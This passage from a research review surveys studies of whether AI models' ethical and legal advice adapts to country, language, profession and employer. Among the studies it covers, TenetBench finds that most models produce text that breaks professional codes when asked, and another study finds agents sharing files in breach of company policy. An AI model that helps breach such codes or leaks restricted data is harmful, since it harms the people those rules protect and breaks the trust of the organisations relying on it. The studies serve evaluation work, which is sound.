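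The two studies give some reason to look for such an effect, but they do not establish one. Any effect would also be small, since even in the ambiguous scenario with the most variation, the spread between languages was only about a third of a point on the five-point scale. A family that asks about the clerk in Bengali would need to explain that complaints go nowhere in their town, because the model can't be expected to infer this from the language.

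### Where the Western lean comes from

Models lean towards Western values even when the prompt doesn't mention a country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which five GPT models' default answers to survey questions were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the later models, naming a country in the prompt improved the match for most countries but did not remove the lean.

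The most common explanation is the training text. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) cites a warning that the text collections models learn from are large but not necessarily diverse. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers on the 48-country study, told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. This fits the explanation, since people there can publish what they think. But these countries also tend to be rich and Western, so it is hard to tell which of these features matters.

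Training models on more text in other languages might not be enough to solve the problem. Farid and colleagues traced phrases in the answers of OLMo-2-32B, a model whose training data is public, back to matching documents. Most of the documents were in the language of the answer (97% for English, 89% for Chinese, 85% for Spanish, and even higher shares for Arabic, Hindi and Russian). Yet when they examined moral reasoning in a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, it was similar across most languages. A model can apparently draw on Chinese or Russian text without reasoning in a locally distinctive way. However, a shared phrase does not prove that a document influenced a verdict. OLMo-2 is also primarily an English-language model, so other models may depend on their sources differently.

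Atari suspects that the later training that makes models polite and safe also contributes. This training often depends on feedback from Western reviewers. A reviewer who marks down an answer for putting family duty above personal choice teaches the model to prefer personal choice in every language. This would help explain why models reason so similarly across languages even when the text they learned from differs.

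The developer's nationality seems to matter less than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with survey data on 19 acts, including divorce and euthanasia. According to Powdthavee, even Chinese-made models answering in Mandarin were closer to Western than to Chinese opinion. Telling a model to answer as a Chinese person made little difference. A government that wants a chatbot to reflect local values may therefore need to do more than have it built domestically.

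Developers can nonetheless change answers on topics they care about. In Powdthavee's second study, DeepSeek was stricter than four American models about the institutional scenarios in Mandarin. It did not differ significantly from them on those scenarios in English, or on private matters in Mandarin. This suggests that its Chinese-language answers are politically moderated, rather than that its values differ in general. Someone in Beijing who asks in Mandarin whether to report a corrupt manager may then get more cautious advice than a colleague who asks in English. That would be over-adaptation, because the facts and the law are the same.

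Researchers cannot yet say how much each of these causes contributes, because most large developers do not publish their training data or the instructions they give to reviewers. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different text, or with reviewers from different countries, and compare their answers.

### What a match with survey answers cannot show

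Knowing national opinion perfectly would not be enough to make a model a good adviser. Suppose a survey finds that most people in a country think divorce is rarely justifiable, and a woman there asks a chatbot whether she may leave a violent husband. The survey question was about divorce in general, and many people who disapprove of it might make an exception for her. Her own beliefs and the law also matter. The average answer can help her estimate roughly how much disapproval to expect from her neighbours, but it does not settle whether she may leave.

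The models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested generally treated prediction and advice as different tasks. When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict a local person's answer, it moved ten times as far towards local opinion as when it was told that the user came from that country. A high score on a prediction test is therefore weak evidence of what a model will tell users there. It is debatable whether models should move further towards local opinion for these users. A Jordanian who asks for the model's view on divorce has not asked what other Jordanians think, and may be asking because they disagree with them.

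National averages also hide minority views. If half a country rates abortion 1 out of 10 (never justifiable) and the other half rates it 10 (always justifiable), the average is 5.5. A model that answers 5.5 matches the national average, even though nobody in the country holds that view.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, avoided this by comparing models with individuals. They put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, a person's agreement with a model is

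agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

On a question with five options, a person who chose 2 and a model that chose 4 would have an agreement score of 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The researchers averaged these scores over the questions that every model had answered.

The models' answers agreed more with those of people who were richer, better educated and from more Western countries. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and personal characteristics together explained considerably more than either alone. A chatbot's answers may therefore match the values of a poor, religious farmer in France less closely than its average score for France suggests.

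Average agreement ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. This does not show that Claude's values are more representative, because the formula favours answers near the middle of the scale, which are never very far from anyone's. A model could score well by giving middling answers, and its advice might be of little use to people on either side of a question.

The study has other limits as a guide to moral advice. Its questions cover values and political opinions broadly, the researchers asked them only in English, and all but one of the countries are in Europe. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to give a usable answer in 21% of attempts. The researchers also excluded eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of these concerned controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the questions on which people in different countries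 are most likely to disagree.

One advantage of the European survey is that models should be less able to answer it from memory. They were probably trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results, so they could score well on that survey by recalling them. Wightman and colleagues chose the European survey partly for this reason. Their study appeared in August 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn. If those models score higher on the World Values Survey, possible memorisation would make the improvement hard to interpret.

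## How guidance holds up across legal systems

Suppose a patient whose epilepsy still causes blackouts refuses to stop driving. The patient's doctor asks a chatbot whether to break confidentiality and tell the authorities. Reporting breaks the patient's trust, and silence endangers other people on the road. These main moral reasons are the same everywhere, but the laws differ.

California doctors must immediately report every patient aged 14 or over whom they diagnose with a disorder characterised by lapses of consciousness, under the state law quoted in the San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Reporting Individuals with Lapse of Consciousness to DMV* (2026). German doctors must keep patients' secrets unless the patient consents or the law provides a ground for disclosure. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Duty of medical confidentiality* (2025) gives the example of a patient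 who drives despite epilepsy. The doctor can be entitled to notify the authorities, but must first try to talk the patient out of driving. In Britain, the driver has the legal duty to inform the licensing agency, the DVLA. According to the DVLA's *General information assessing fitness to drive*, doctors should notify the agency if the driver cannot or will not.

| Place | Should the doctor report? | The doctor's legal position |
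|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, immediately | The law requires the report |
| Germany | Possibly, after trying to dissuade the patient | The law permits the report but punishes unlawful disclosure |
| Britain | Yes, if the driver cannot or will not | Official guidance calls for the report, but the legal duty is the driver's |

### How law bears on ethical advice

A legal duty can change what advice a doctor needs. A Californian doctor has to report the patient, so the useful advice is mostly about how to do it. A German doctor can choose whether to report, and so still needs advice about whether the patient is dangerous enough to justify breaking a confidence.

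Penalties affect what is prudent. German doctors who unlawfully disclose a secret risk a fine or up to a year in prison. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, a doctor in California who makes a required report is not liable to the patient for it. An adviser who left out the threat of prison would give bad advice, even though the threat does not make an act wrong. The order of steps can matter too. A German doctor who followed Californian advice and reported at once, without first trying to dissuade the patient, could break the law even if a report would have been justified a week later.

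The law also shapes what people expect of each other. A German patient can reasonably expect the doctor to raise the problem with them before telling anyone else, so an unannounced report would be more of a betrayal there. These expectations also affect what patients reveal. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thinks they should inform the agency when others may be at risk, even without the patient's agreement. But its *Reporting concerns to the DVLA* explains that it opposes mandatory reporting because it fears this would erode trust. Its guidance, *Confidentiality*, warns that patients may avoid seeking medical help. If enough people with epilepsy did so, a law meant to make roads safer could increase the number of untreated drivers.

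That disagreement is about what the law should be, so looking up the current law cannot resolve it. Even a clear legal duty leaves some ethical questions open, such as whether the Californian doctor should tell the patient before sending the report. A law may also be unjust, and obeying it could then be wrong. Laws on automated decisions, by contrast, mainly affect how an organisation may use a tool.

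A model would also be wrong to infer from the epilepsy case that California generally demands more disclosure than Germany. If a patient tells a German psychiatrist about a planned murder, the psychiatrist must notify the authorities. California also requires therapists to act, but not necessarily by notifying the authorities. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. A later bill, described in the California Board of Psychology's *SB 1134 (Yee)- Persons of Unsound Mind* (2012), renamed the "duty to warn and protect" the "duty to protect".

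### When the question names no country

The doctor in the epilepsy case may not think to tell the chatbot where they work. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules models describe when a question doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Patient rights and informed consent rules", and removed the names of countries, laws and agencies.

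Seven models answered 60 prompts in English and in Chinese. Four came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). The researchers ran every prompt once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer, which produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual reader recorded whether each answer described one country's system, compared several or stayed general, without seeing which model had written it. A second reader checked 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 125.

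The table combines the results for all seven models.

| Added instruction | English prompts answered for the United States | Chinese prompts answered for China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without an instruction to give one answer, most answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general. Adding that instruction tripled the share that assumed the United States, although it contained no information about the user's location. A company that tells its chatbot to be brief and decisive could therefore cause this problem unintentionally. About half the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China regardless of the instruction, and most of the others stayed general.

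The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's nationality. When models had to give one answer in English, the Chinese-made models assumed the United States more often than the American ones (81.1% against 69.6%). Under all three instructions, all seven models were more likely to assume China when prompted in Chinese and the United States when prompted in English. The models still differed widely. Across the three instructions, GPT-5.4 assumed the United States in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

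Language had a much weaker effect in the studies of moral opinion, where changing the language alone mostly failed to bring models' answers closer to local views. Someone who writes in Chinese may therefore get China's rules but moral judgments that are no closer to Chinese views than those in an English answer.

A model can give accurate legal information for the wrong country. If a user who has lost a job in Canada doesn't name a country, the model might correctly describe American unemployment insurance, even if it could describe the Canadian rules equally well. Training it on more law would not correct that mistake, but including the word "Canada" in the question might. Wang and Suresh graded only which country the legal details belonged to, not whether they were accurate. They also cite a Canadian business magazine's 2026 report that accountants had to correct AI tax guidance that applied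 American rules to Canadian taxpayers.

The study has several limits:

- The prompts are bare noun phrases. Real users give more clues, and can correct a model in their next message.
- Translation may explain part of the Chinese result. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One also contains *xingzheng fuyi*, mainland China's own term for an administrative review. Assuming China is a more reasonable guess in that case than the researchers' description of the prompts suggests.
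- Companies may add hidden instructions to the models they offer online, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of language.
- They tested only two languages, and did not study whether users notice or act on answers for the wrong country.

The prompts are also about rules rather than what someone ought to do. An ethical answer that depends on the law would probably go wrong in the same way, but the study does not test this.

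### American framing in everyday questions

Questions from real users better show how often the problem arises in practice. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,077 English questions that people asked chatbots about sensitive subjects such as health, money, law and moral values. Part of the evaluation checks for American framing that the user did not ask for.

An AI grader first checks whether the question points to a country, for instance by naming a US state or Britain's National Health Service. If no country is indicated, the answer fails when it treats American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as universal. It passes if it makes clear that the information is American or prompts the user to check local rules. If the question points to a country other than the US, the answer should use that country's rules. For example, one user asked about the ethics and law of a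 17-year-old in the UK refusing lifesaving treatment.

Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed 3.0% of the time on questions that called for judgment, advice or analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 9.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 13.4%. Search lowered Gemini's rate to 9.5% but raised GPT-5.4's to 10.2% and Claude's to 20.6%. One possible reason for the increases is that English searches return many American pages, so a model that looks up the rules without knowing the country may find more American detail to repeat.

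These rates are much lower than the 74.5% in Wang and Suresh's test, partly because many of the questions Ceron and colleagues used, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere. The failure rate must be higher among questions whose answers vary by country, but Ceron and colleagues do not report it separately.

The grading is also uncertain, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Two people who graded a sample of answers agreed only weakly about American framing, even after discussing their disagreements (a score of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers checked the AI grader on just 31 examples of this kind.

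### When the question names the place

Once a question names the place, the best models usually choose the right legal answer from a list. In *CROSSLEX*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested models on the laws of China, California and Germany, using 6,149 questions on 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. The questions in each set share one description of a situation, which names no country, so only the law changes between them. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may need a guardian's approval to be valid in China and a legal representative's consent in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

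The test has three tasks. In the first, the model must choose the right conclusion for one named place. In the second, it must pick the option that gives the correct conclusions for all three places. In the third, it must assign each place the right conclusion from a pool of possible ones.

| Model | One place | All three, as a ready-made set | All three, matched separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
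| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop in the last column as a failure to keep legal systems apart. That would be a serious weakness for a hospital group that wanted one policy on dangerous drivers for its clinics in several countries, because a model might describe three real rules but assign them to the wrong clinics.

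The test itself may account for part of the drop, though. GPT-5.6 was right about each place roughly half the time, and about all three 43.7% of the time, so when it failed it usually got all three wrong. A model that had merely confused two legal systems would normally get the third right, whereas trouble with the format of the task could make it miss all three. The researchers also kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all agreed on the answer, which legal reviewers then checked, so it would be strange if the successors to two of those models had lost the ability to answer more than half of the matching questions.

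The same selection makes the first two columns look better than they should, because it removed questions on which the models gave different answers. A model's accuracy on difficult or disputed law is probably lower.

The models were also much worse at citing the law than at choosing the answer. For questions about one place, the four models' citations scored between 46 and 61 out of 100 for matching the correct sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose every answer correctly but had the lowest citation score. A doctor checking its advice could end up reading the wrong statute.

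#### Accuracy in three English-speaking cities

Legal accuracy can vary between places that share a language. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 Reddit requests for legal advice into short scenarios about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They asked three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer each scenario for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, citing and summarising a specific provision. Two qualified lawyers then compared the summaries with the law.

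| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Some errors would do little harm. In one case, a model correctly explained that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days, but cited the wrong subsection. Others were far more serious. Asked about a defendant in Sydney who flees before trial, a model cited a provision that instead covers court applications by offenders whose parole has been revoked.

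The researchers suggest that models learn less about smaller legal systems because people write less about them. California has about 39 million people, and New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, has about 8 million. The results within Sydney fit this explanation. Errors appeared in 39% of the summaries that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, and in all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy law. But the two laws also cover different subjects, so population may not fully explain the difference.

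Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. CrossLex cannot show how many fewer, because choosing a conclusion from a list is easier than finding and summarising a provision. The Sydney study also graded the summaries rather than the advice, which could be sound even when the citation was wrong.

Curran and colleagues put each question to each model ten times and found that the more often a model repeated its most common answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain an error. A company could ask a model the same legal question several times and warn the user when the answers vary. This would not catch an assumption about the country if the model makes it every time.

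### Whether the model can simply ask

Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask where the user is when the answer depends on local rules and the user has not named a place. The doctor in the epilepsy case could answer in one word, and CrossLex suggests that a current model would then often choose the right rule.

But a model that asked about location in every conversation would be tiresome. Wang and Suresh point out that the extra work could fall hardest on recent immigrants, international students and others who do not know the local terms. A newcomer to Australia may not know whether to name the country, the state or the city. Some people also have good reasons not to say where they are. A worker without immigration papers who asks about reporting an abusive employer may not want a technology company to know their location.

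Instead of asking where the user works, a model can answer straight away and state its assumption in the first line, for example "This applies to doctors in California". Californian users then get their answer without an extra question, and others can correct the assumption. This works only if users read the line and realise that the rules elsewhere might differ. Asking first is better when following the wrong country's rules could do serious harm, as it could for a German doctor who reports a patient without trying to dissuade them.

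Either approach requires the model to detect that the answer depends on the place. That may be difficult with ethical questions, which often do not look like legal ones. For example, a doctor might ask "Would it be wrong to tell someone about my patient's driving?" without mentioning the law.

Asking a doctor "Where do you live?" can also fail to identify which office should receive a report, because that can depend on the patient's address. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Reporting Disorders Characterized by Lapses of Consciousness* directs doctors to report residents of Pasadena and Long Beach to those cities' own health departments.

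Several laws may apply even when everyone lives in one city. The San Francisco policy covers both the state law that requires a report and the federal privacy law that permits it. A model that used only the privacy law might wrongly advise against reporting. In Sydney, a worker who loses a job and the rented home that came with it may need advice on both federal employment law and state tenancy law.

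Reliable guidance is harder to give when a case crosses borders. Suppose a psychiatrist in Germany treats a patient by video after the patient moves to California, and the patient threatens to kill a neighbour there. If the chatbot asks only where the psychiatrist is, the answer "Germany" won't show that Californian law may also apply. The chatbot would also need to ask where the patient and the neighbour are, and where the psychiatrist is licensed. Even then, it may be unclear which duties bind the psychiatrist, who might have to act to protect the neighbour before a lawyer could settle the question.

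## How guidance holds up across professions and organisations

People under the same laws can have different duties because they do different jobs. Professional codes bind everyone in an occupation. Contracts add duties to a particular employer or client, and internal policies settle points that a code leaves open, such as which gifts staff may accept from suppliers. Reporting lines determine who should hear about a problem first. Unwritten rules cover much of the rest, such as whether a junior engineer may correct a senior one in front of a client.

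Asscher and Musolesi (2026) explain in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* that ethicists disagree about where professional duties come from. One view is that they come from the profession's purpose. Doctors, for instance, may ask strangers intrusive questions because treatment depends on the answers. Many writers think general morality takes priority when it conflicts with a professional duty, while others deny that professions have a separate morality at all. Members of a profession also disagree with each other, as translators do about how to balance loyalty to the source text against the client's needs. There isn't always, therefore, a single professional norm for a chatbot to apply.

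### Honesty in medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers both have a duty of honesty, but they owe it first to different people. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) compared the duty across professional codes and guidance. A doctor should normally tell the patient the whole truth, including about the doctor's own mistakes. The main exception, therapeutic privilege, applies only if the doctor believes that hearing the information would itself cause this particular patient serious harm, beyond ordinary distress. The doctor must also consult colleagues, record the expected benefits and harms, and plan to tell the patient once they can bear it. A family's request for silence does not meet that test, though a patient's own request not to know can justify silence on separate grounds.

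A lawyer owes candour first to the court, and must not knowingly mislead it and must correct false statements, even if the correction damages the client's case. Outside court, confidentiality limits what the lawyer may reveal. If continuing to act would assist a fraud, the lawyer must first stop acting for the client rather than expose them. Solicitors in England and Wales must normally tell clients any material information they know, so it is too strong as a general rule to say, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi do, that lawyers have no comparable duty to volunteer unwelcome news to clients.

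A chatbot that applied the doctor's exception to law could advise a lawyer to leave a false statement uncorrected because the truth would devastate the client. In finance, honesty mainly means giving accurate information to the market as a whole, and in intelligence work it is owed to ministers and oversight bodies.

### Testing advice across four professions

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi built their test from 24 documents, including the codes of the American Medical Association and England's Solicitors Regulation Authority. They recorded what the documents require on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, as well as whom each duty protects and when exceptions apply. They then wrote 107 scenarios with help from AI. Eighty covered ordinary rules, 24 covered exceptions, and three were contested cases that were not scored. Twelve models answered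 each scenario ten times. Three AI judges scored the recommended action 1 if it matched the professional rule, 0.5 if it partly matched and 0 otherwise. The judges also classified the reason the model gave.

The recommended actions scored 95.9% on average. The lowest-scoring combination, confidentiality in medicine, scored 90.6%. Model averages ranged from 90.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.

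These scores show that models can usually identify the right response in such cases, but they are weaker evidence of whether models adapt to the profession. In one set of scenarios, someone asks a direct question and the true answer is unwelcome. A patient asks about returning to a physical job, a client about winning a trial, a saver about retiring at 60 and an informant about help if things go wrong. The right response in all four is a candid answer, so a model could get full marks without considering the profession.

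The exceptions are a better test, because the right action changes with the facts. For example, a solicitor should make an uncontroversial filing due that day if the client is unconscious in hospital, but should keep trying to reach a client who has missed two calls when no deadline is near. Of the relevant answers, 3.5% followed the ordinary rule when an exception applied (under-adaptation), and 1.3% invoked an exception when the facts did not meet its conditions (over-adaptation).

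Models gave the correct professional reason much less often than the correct action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best, with the correct reason in 76.9% of its answers, and Gemma 2 27B did worst, at 25.6%. Across all the models, 46.1% of answers drew on the right professional framework, 42.1% appealed to a general principle such as honesty, and 10.7% relied on ordinary moral intuition. The instructions asked models to think the case through and decide but didn't ask them to cite a code, so a model that cited none may still have known the relevant one. Without a reference, however, the user has no rule to check. For example, a solicitor told only that "privacy matters" cannot tell from that answer when the duty of confidentiality ends.

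#### When only the stakes change

A second experiment varied features that should not have affected the answer. The researchers turned 18 situations into 144 scenarios by naming the profession or leaving it implicit, making the model the decision-maker or an adviser, and raising or lowering the stakes. Naming the profession raised the average score only from 88.1% to 89.1%. The model's role made a similarly small difference (89.0% as decision-maker, 88.1% as adviser).

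The stakes mattered much more. Models averaged 93.7% when stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low, although the researchers had kept both versions on the same side of every professional threshold. Some swings within that average were much larger, including some in the opposite direction.

| Duty | Model | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty in medicine | Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 8.8% |
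| Honesty in medicine | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 23.8% |
| Honesty in law | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 19.7% |
| Confidentiality in medicine | Gemma 3 27B | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Confidentiality in medicine | Command A | 53.8% | 96.2% |

Models favour disclosure more as the stakes rise, which explains the medical results. This tendency raises their scores when the doctor should tell the patient the truth regardless of the stakes, but lowers them when the danger to others is not serious enough to justify breaking a confidence. A doctor who asked Llama 3.1 70B about withholding something minor would probably get advice to keep quiet, even though the duty of candour still applied. Some doctors might think a trivial omission needs no mention, so the result depends partly on how the researchers interpreted the duty.

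Nobody from the four professions checked those interpretations or the scenarios. Most of the documents are British, American or international, so the test cannot show whether models can distinguish an Indian lawyer's duties from an English lawyer's. The three AI judges were also among the 12 models tested, though they did not see which model had written each answer. Their disagreements hardly affect the main result, since the average score for actions stays between 93.1% and 96.8% whichever judge is used. They affect the scores for reasons more, since one judge found the correct professional reason in 28.9% of answers and another in 50.6%.

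### When a professional asks for a document instead of advice

Many professionals ask a chatbot for work without mentioning an ethical question. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with 3,433 requests, each conflicting with a clause in one of 15 Russian professional codes. For example, a procurement officer might ask for a text justifying the choice of a particular supplier when the code forbids the favouritism behind that choice. The benchmark paired each request with a legitimate one set in the same situation, to detect models that refused everything.

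Of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode tested, 11 produced the forbidden content for most of the requests, usually without a warning. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings came alongside the forbidden content. Models did best on clauses that protect confidential information, and weaker models respected prohibitions twice as often as positive obligations. Two of the three models tested both with and without reasoning did worse when they reasoned before answering.

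These results look much worse than ContextAdapt's. The models, codes and language differ, and so does the task. ContextAdapt put the choice to the model directly, whereas these users only asked for a text. A model that can give the correct rule when asked may still fail to apply it when nobody raises the issue.

An AI judge graded these answers too, but the evidence for its reliability is stronger. Specialists labelled 1,860 items without seeing its verdicts and mostly agreed with it. When the researchers replaced the clause with one from another profession's code, 91.3% of the judge's findings of a breach disappeared, so it was largely applying the code rather than moral standards of its own. But the test covers only duties that a text can breach, which were about a fifth of the clauses the researchers examined. They also generated tests from two English-language codes from other jurisdictions,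 which shows that the method works elsewhere but does not show that a model would score the same there.

### Organisations with different rules

Employers in the same profession and country can give opposite instructions. *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025) compares the AI policies of ten European news organisations and ten universities. In Germany, *Der Spiegel*'s policy allows AI to draft articles under supervision, while the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s does not. A policy can also be strict about one use and permissive about another. *Le Parisien* reserves articles for human writers but allows AI-generated photorealistic images, while the *Financial Times* prohibits AI for both. Among the universities, ETH Zurich rules out fully automated grading, and KTH in Stockholm limits AI use to predefined prompts. These differences show that an AI tool would need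 the employer's policy to advise workers correctly, but the paper did not test whether any tool would follow it.

Models follow a single written policy well but make far more errors when several apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the policies of 30 invented companies. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask a food company's chatbot what to have for lunch. One policy lets the chatbot describe products and another forbids personalised medical advice, so it should describe the lunches without recommending one for the customer's condition. The models mishandled 33.1% of such requests. Five of them also answered matching questions that each involved one policy, with error rates between 2.4% and 4.2%. Models often released information before completing a required step, such as checking who was asking.

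The researchers chose requests that were likely to expose failures, so 33.1% is not an everyday error rate. But the AI judge missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found. When tested with the same method, the public chatbots of three US cities gave 44 wrong answers out of 90. Many of these policies concern customer service more than ethics, but the dying patient's doctor also has to apply several rules at once.

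#### The same models in two organisations

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, compared how well the same models reproduced the judgment of two organisations. One was the European Court of Human Rights, represented by 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. The other was a German lender, represented by 1,000 consumer credit records. The researchers estimated how much weight each organisation gave to each factor in a case, such as delay in a trial or the length of a loan. They did the same for the models and compared the two sets of weights:

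similarity = (o · m) / (|o| × |m|)

Here *o* is the list of the organisation's weights and *m* is the model's. A score of 1 means that both lists weight the factors in the same proportions, 0 means that the lists are unrelated, and −1 means that they are opposed.

| Model | Similarity to the court | Similarity to the credit records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | −0.04 |
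| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | −0.25 |

The models that best matched the court were no closer to the lender than the others. Telling models how the organisation had weighed the factors in the past raised Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity to the court by 0.68, but no model got above 0.21 for the credit records. The court publishes its reasoning, so models may have learned its approach in training, whereas a lender's approach is harder to find. Alternatively, language models may be poorly suited to the credit task, where they were right only 44% to 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. The study covered only two organisations, which do very different work, so its results cannot separate these explanations.

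#### Studies of construction and software

Evidence on ethical guidance within particular industries is weaker still. In *The Ethical Compass of the Machine*, Azie and Meng (2025) gave chatbots 12 dilemmas from construction management, on topics such as safety pressures and conflicts of interest, and interviewed 12 professionals. ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.35 out of 5, Gemini's 4.21 and LLaMA's 3.92. Despite these scores, the advice was generic and rarely mentioned specific UK regulations. The paper is inconsistent about whether it tested two models or three. The study did not repeat the dilemmas for a second organisation with different rules, so the scores do not show whether the advice would have changed.

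*Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) describes a tool that drafts ethics requirements for software. One copy of a model proposes requirements, others criticise their quality and ethics, and another writes up the result. The researchers who built it tried it on two Saudi projects, a system that detects fake reviews in Arabic and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. They compared its output with requirements drawn from an interview with one researcher on each project.

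| | Review system (8 requirements) | Sign language app (13 requirements) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent tool | 7 found (87.5%) | 7 found (53.8%) |
| Single model | 6 found (75.0%) | 8 found (61.5%) |

Each approach found 14 of the 21 requirements, so the debate between agents brought no overall gain on this measure. The debate did produce more new ideas, with 16 relevant requirements that neither the interviews nor the single model had suggested. Both approaches missed project-specific rules, such as one to ignore expressions whose meaning varies between Arabic dialects. The single model once listed training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs as a requirement, but not consistently when the researchers repeated the prompt. The main results come from one run per project. Because the two products differ, the study also does not show whether the tool would adapt its requirements if a second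 organisation built the same product.

### Rules and history that nobody writes down

A manager who discovers a serious problem may learn not to report it directly, because that could make the boss look negligent for missing it. Instead, the manager mentions it informally until the right people know and nobody is on record as having reported it. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, take this example from the sociologist Robert Jackall's 1988 book about corporate managers.

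Their own experiment used milder office situations. Players wrote emails as a human resources officer at a fictional company in five scenarios. In one, they had to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o played the recipients and judged the results. People passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. These figures reflect GPT-4o's judgements, which may differ from those of real colleagues. The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's varied more. A style that suits a bank could annoy people in a small workshop, but the researchers did not test a second company.

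Some local knowledge exists in an organisation's records but never reaches the model. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an employee who asks an AI assistant to share an onboarding folder with a colleague. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only human resources staff and managers may see, but its name does not indicate this. In 60 cases like this, five models each broke the organisation's policy between 54 and 59 times. The researchers deliberately hid the decisive facts, so the figures do not measure how often this happens at work, but they show that a capable model cannot make up for missing facts. A separate checking program with access to the organisation's records judged 93% of the actions correctly.

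Other knowledge isn't recorded anywhere. Experienced staff often follow rules that they would struggle to state. A nurse may know which consultants welcome questions and which resent them, or that a ward changed how it speaks to families after a complaint years ago. Weller and Barkett suggest that such tacit knowledge may be one reason why written guidance helped the models so little in the credit task. Some rules, such as keeping bad news away from the director, survive only because nobody writes them down, and a company is unlikely to include them in a system prompt.

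### When the organisation's own rules are the problem

A tool that learned every unwritten rule in the companies Jackall studied would help managers hide problems. Concealing a danger is still wrong when an employer makes it policy, so the tool would give bad advice even if it matched the workplace perfectly.

The credit records raise a similar worry. Weller and Barkett found that a borrower's sex and marital status counted for about as much in these records as housing or property, and foreign-worker status also carried weight. When the researchers described the lender's past approach, the models gave more weight to ordinary factors such as the size of the loan, but not to these personal ones. The models may have been right not to, or they may be generally unable to follow the lender's approach. The records may also reflect which borrowers repaid rather than how loan officers judged them,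 in which case the weights don't describe the lender's policy.

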